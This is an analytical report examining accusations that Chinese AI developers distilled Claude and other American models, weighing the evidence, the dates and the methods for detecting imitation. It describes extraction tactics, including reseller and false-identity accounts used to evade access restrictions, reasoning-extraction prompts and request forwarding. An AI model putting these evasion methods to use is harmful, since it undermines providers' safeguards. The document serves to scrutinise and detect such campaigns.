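In February 2026, Anthropic accused three developers of collecting answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent a letter about DeepSeek to a US House committee. According to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had kept taking ChatGPT's outputs over the past year to build its own models.

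The White House followed in April with a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The letter's figures were 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a report carried by Euronext. The alleged campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

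Two longer documents appeared in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and accuses six other companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The accusers say the developers got around access restrictions by using resellers and accounts opened under false identities.

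The table gives Anthropic's June and September counts, all of which are minimums except the daily averages. The averages were calculated by taking "May to July" to mean all 92 days.

| Document | Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September report | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
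| September report | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September report | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September report | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September report | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Adding the two Alibaba figures would double-count exchanges from 1 May to 5 June, because both figures cover those dates. If the traffic in the June letter was steady, about 5.8 million of its exchanges took place in April, and the total from 22 April to the end of July would be about 157 million, not 180 million, provided Anthropic counted the same way both times. The other rows cover periods of such different lengths that the totals are a poor guide to intensity. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

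The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges over ten days in June cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were requests from its own customers, and Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. In the notation of Pang and colleagues, the counts are closer to $|A|$, the number of answers a developer received, than to $|A^D|$, the number that went into its training set. The accusers have not published $\rho$ or $\eta$ for any of these models and may not know them.

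### Who sent the queries

Anthropic has published more about this claim than about the others. In its February post, Anthropic says it compared IP addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, traffic timing also fitted the company's public product plans. Other companies in the industry, which Anthropic does not name, had seen the same actors on their own services.

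This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, and only a provider can gather it. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so an outsider can't check how many accounts it linked to a company by name and how many it linked only because they behaved like those accounts. Linking accounts by behavior is more likely to include someone else's traffic. Anthropic reports that accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February it described a reseller that mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When several companies share accounts, the count for each depends on how well the provider can separate their requests.

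An employee's actions are also not always the company's. A summary by Just Security says OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* attributes OpenAI's finding about employees' accounts to an internal review. An employee could have been working on a private project, although shared payments and synchronised traffic, which Anthropic reported in DeepSeek's case, make that less likely.

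The wording of news reports can hide this difference. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) summarises a new accusation OpenAI made on 30 September as Moonshot using distillation on a wide scale to improve its models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports the narrower claim that OpenAI had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

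Suspicious behaviour alone is weaker evidence than a link between an account and a named person or organisation. According to Semafor, the signs OpenAI looks for include scoring its models' responses, trying to extract the models' reasoning and generating large amounts of synthetic data. A university group comparing chatbots might do all of these. The signs are useful for choosing which accounts to investigate, but they aren't enough to show that an account's owner is building a competitor.

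Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, which gives Anthropic a reason to ask for new rules. These interests do not make the records false, but they are a reason to ask an independent auditor to examine them, which Anthropic could allow without publishing its customers' data.

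### Whether the answers entered training

A provider's logs don't show how its answers are later used, so Anthropic infers this partly from the prompts. For example, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This is a convenient format for training data and not something most customers need. A developer that was only studying Claude's reasoning could have sent the same prompts, though 150,000 exchanges would be a lot for that.

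The timing of MiniMax's campaign makes it more likely that MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was working on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that wanted good training data would switch quickly, but so would one that wanted the best programming assistant for its staff. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work.

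By September, Anthropic claimed to know much more, including that Alibaba had converted Claude's written reasoning into data for supervised fine-tuning and used it to train Qwen models. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows this. It may have learned it from Alibaba's requests to Claude, since several of the accused developers used Claude to build their training systems. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, while Zhipu had Claude filter training data. A provider that receives such requests can see part of the training process. If Anthropic has similar exchanges with Alibaba, publishing a few with private details removed would strengthen the accusation considerably.

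Anonymous industry insiders provide other evidence. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, they told Reuters in November that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot. One added that Moonshot had begun to distil from models by Google and Meta because it was harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that did not train on other companies' model outputs would have no reason to slow down when it lost access to them. But readers can't judge whether the sources were well placed to know, and both companies were also short of computing power, which could have slowed them.

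The strongest public evidence of training on American models' outputs comes from the researchers who did the training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

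These papers identify the teacher, the data and the student, which the public accusations rarely do. They also show that training a Qwen model on the outputs of American models was ordinary enough for Alibaba to publish the method. But they describe research models trained on OpenAI's outputs, so they don't show that the Qwen models Alibaba sells learned from Claude.

### Which models learned from them

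Anthropic names the resulting versions only for Alibaba (Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). It counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba from May to July, but an answer recorded in July can't have helped train a version finished in the spring. Unless readers know when Alibaba trained each version, they can't tell how many of the exchanges could have been used to train each one.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name more models, but some of their dates do not fit the models' release dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek did update R1 in May 2025, and it kept updating V3 until it released V3.2 in December. The next table compares these dates with the release dates of ten of the listed models.

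| Listed model | Released | Available for R1, January 2025 | Available for the R1 update, May 2025 | Available for V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | for about six days | yes |
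| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no | yes |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product name. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The original R1 could therefore have learned from only two of the ten models in the table. The May update could have learned from some of the others, but not from GPT-5, which came out more than two months later. Later versions of V3 could have learned from all ten. V3.1, released in August 2025, could also reason at length before answering, as R1 did, so the agencies may be using "R1 and V3" loosely for everything DeepSeek built in 2025. Even if they are, a period that ends in mid-2025 can't include Claude Sonnet 4.5.

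These errors are a reason to be less confident in the claim about which models DeepSeek trained, but they don't show that DeepSeek was innocent. The agencies could have good evidence that DeepSeek queried all twelve models and still have matched them with the wrong student models. The advisory's passage on DeepSeek doesn't explain how the agencies matched them, so the dates are one of the few things a reader can check.

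The same caution applies to Moonshot's Kimi K3. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which White House adviser Michael Kratsios had already alleged in July. But Anthropic, which owns Fable 5, says that the campaigns it detected after February targeted its Opus models, and that nearly all the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. In its report, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic may have told the agencies more than it published, but it has not publicly backed up their claim.

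Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, disputed the July accusation by pointing to the models' release dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic remark that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. But according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Fable 5 was already in use before Anthropic restricted it on 12 June, at least 33 days before K3's release. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers at a late stage, because fine-tuning takes far less time than pretraining. Xian's dates still make it very unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to K3's pretraining, and they leave little time for collecting data, training and testing.

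### How much the models gained

None of the accusers appears to have published a measurement of how much the victim's answers affected an accused model. This would require comparing the model with a version trained the same way but without those answers, which only the accused developer could easily build.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the accused developers collected. It gives no figures, and the finding does not show whether distillation improved Qwen. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, mainly because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the data that DeepSeek took from others. The criticism is fair if DeepSeek trained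 on such data, but the agencies do not estimate what the data was worth.

The number of answers collected is a weak guide to how much a model benefits from training on them. Even 1% of the 151 million answers would have given Alibaba about 1.5 million examples, nearly twice the number that DeepSeek used to train R1's Qwen students, so the collection was large enough to matter. But Muennighoff and colleagues got about as much benefit from 1,000 selected examples as from all 59,000, so millions of additional answers may add very little.

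An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to Khaleej Times. Moonshot similarly told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, The Business Times reports. K3 could have gained from both its architecture and training on Claude's answers. Moonshot could test its explanation by training the old and new architectures on the same data, which would let outsiders see how much of the improvement the architecture does not explain.

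Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect the later training that produces intermediate releases, whereas flagship models depend more on computing power for pretraining. If he is right, a developer that loses access to Claude but keeps its computers should have more trouble with updates than with new base models. The recent delays are only a rough test of this, because new US limits on overseas computing took effect on 19 November. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule by then, which one of Reuters' sources attributed partly to safeguards against distillation, but the new limits could delay it further.

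### Replies from the accused

Most of the accused companies have said little. Euronext reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and Deccan Chronicle reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond in February. A company may have legal reasons not to comment, so its silence is not evidence of guilt.

The Chinese government has responded more often. In the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote the commerce ministry's response to the September advisory. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The first claim disputes the facts but does not address any particular account or model. The second is about whether the conduct was wrong, which matters only if the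 conduct took place. According to Khaleej Times, Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in July, saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

That month the ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The quoted statement includes no company names, model names or query counts. A reader who doubts the American advisory because it gives too little detail has at least as much reason to doubt this claim.

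Shen reports that several independent experts called the charge against Kimi K3 "political" or "reckless" and complained that US officials had offered no justification. Some also argued that copyright does not protect a model's output, so training on it is not theft of intellectual property. The complaint about evidence seems right, and the September advisory only partly addresses it, naming Fable 5 as a source without publishing proof. The copyright argument does not settle whether Moonshot broke a contract or used false accounts.

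### Developers that own the backbone

Alibaba makes its own backbone, so if the accusation is correct, Qwen is both the backbone and the imitation. An examiner who wants the backbone as it was before any imitation training can get it only if Alibaba supplies it or has already published it.

Rawat and colleagues had good results from comparing a suspect with its predecessor, but an examiner who used an earlier Qwen as the substitute would need a version from before the alleged copying began. Anthropic alleges that Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all learned from Claude, so comparing 3.5 with 3.6 might show little change and lead the examiner to clear an imitation. A version from before the alleged copying would differ from the suspect in many other ways.

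The problem also affects developers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the third firm in the earlier example had fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 on its own help-desk transcripts. Its assistant would be legitimate under the workable definition, because those transcripts contain none of Claude's answers. A sensitive test might still find traces of Claude that the assistant inherited from its backbone. Anthropic would have to test the original Qwen 3.6 before accusing the firm.

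Some of the alleged uses of Claude would leave none of its text in the training data, as with the grades that helped select the examples for s1. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide reinforcement learning. It also says that Zhipu, while distilling another American company's leading model, used Claude mostly to grade that model's responses. Anthropic might call Claude a victim in that campaign too, but a test for Claude's wording would probably find nothing, while a test for the other model's wording might succeed.

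### An open model on the list of victims

The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training other models on GPT-oss-20b's outputs. In the accompanying usage policy, OpenAI essentially asks users to obey the law. Moonshot could have downloaded the model, run it on its own machines and trained Kimi on millions of the model's answers without opening an OpenAI account.

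That would be permitted distillation, so GPT-oss-20b would be a teacher but not a victim of extraction. This would change only if Moonshot used the model through a hosting service whose own terms prohibited such training. A host's logs might also explain how the agencies learned of it, because OpenAI would have no record of a copy running on Moonshot's computers.

This one entry complicates any test of Kimi for signs of OpenAI's models, though it doesn't weaken the claims about closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-oss-20b probably shares some response patterns with OpenAI's closed models, since the same company trained them all. A resemblance between Kimi and GPT-5 could therefore come from GPT-oss-20b's answers, which Moonshot had every right to use. A suitable control would be the same backbone fine-tuned on GPT-oss-20b's answers. Kimi would have to resemble GPT-5 more than this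 control does for the resemblance to be evidence of extraction from GPT-5.

### Answers that someone else collected

Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to access Claude. The people who typed the questions wanted answers, not training data, so their behaviour would look normal in Anthropic's logs. According to the same report, MiniMax set up such a service itself, through a company with no visible connection to MiniMax.

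In SenseTime's case, tracing the queries to their senders would lead to customers who did nothing to build a model. Useful evidence would show that the records were sold or that they appear in the training data. An output test could also help if the owner knew which of its logged questions to put to the suspect model.

### Services that pass on the victim's answers

Anthropic's September report also describes services that showed Claude's answers to customers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. It says DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from people using its models through certain programming tools. Both companies allegedly also kept some of the exchanges for training, which is a separate act from forwarding requests.

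An output test on such a service may be testing the victim model, Claude. The answers would then contain Claude's style, its mistakes and any watermark at full strength, even if the company had never trained a model on Claude's outputs. The examiner would correctly detect Claude but wrongly conclude that Kimi had been trained on those outputs.

Partial forwarding is harder to recognise. Suppose that Kimi agrees with Claude on 60% of a set of questions, and that Claude agrees with its own earlier answers 90% of the time. If the service forwards a share $r$ of the questions, the agreement an examiner should expect is

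$$(1-r) \times 60\% + r \times 90\%$$

With $r = 0.2$, this comes to 66%. An examiner who compared this with a control at 60% could mistake the difference for a modest effect of training. Looking at individual answers would help, because a forwarded answer comes entirely from Claude, whereas an imitation's resemblance to Claude should be spread more evenly across its answers.

If the developer has published the model's weights, a better precaution is to download them and run the model on a separate computer, so that nothing can forward the questions. If the downloaded model behaves differently from the service under the same settings, the service is running a different version or adding something, possibly another company's model. The examiner should also send questions to the service in more than one way. If DeepSeek forwarded only requests from particular programming tools, its own model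 would have answered questions typed into the ordinary chat window, while the same questions sent through one of those tools could have gone to Claude.

Forwarding could turn a careful developer into an unwitting imitator. Suppose a small firm gets Moonshot's written permission to train on Kimi's answers, collects them through the service and keeps complete records. If some of those answers came from Claude, the firm has trained its model on a victim's output, and it could not have discovered this from its contract or logs. A watermark in Claude's answers might reveal it later.
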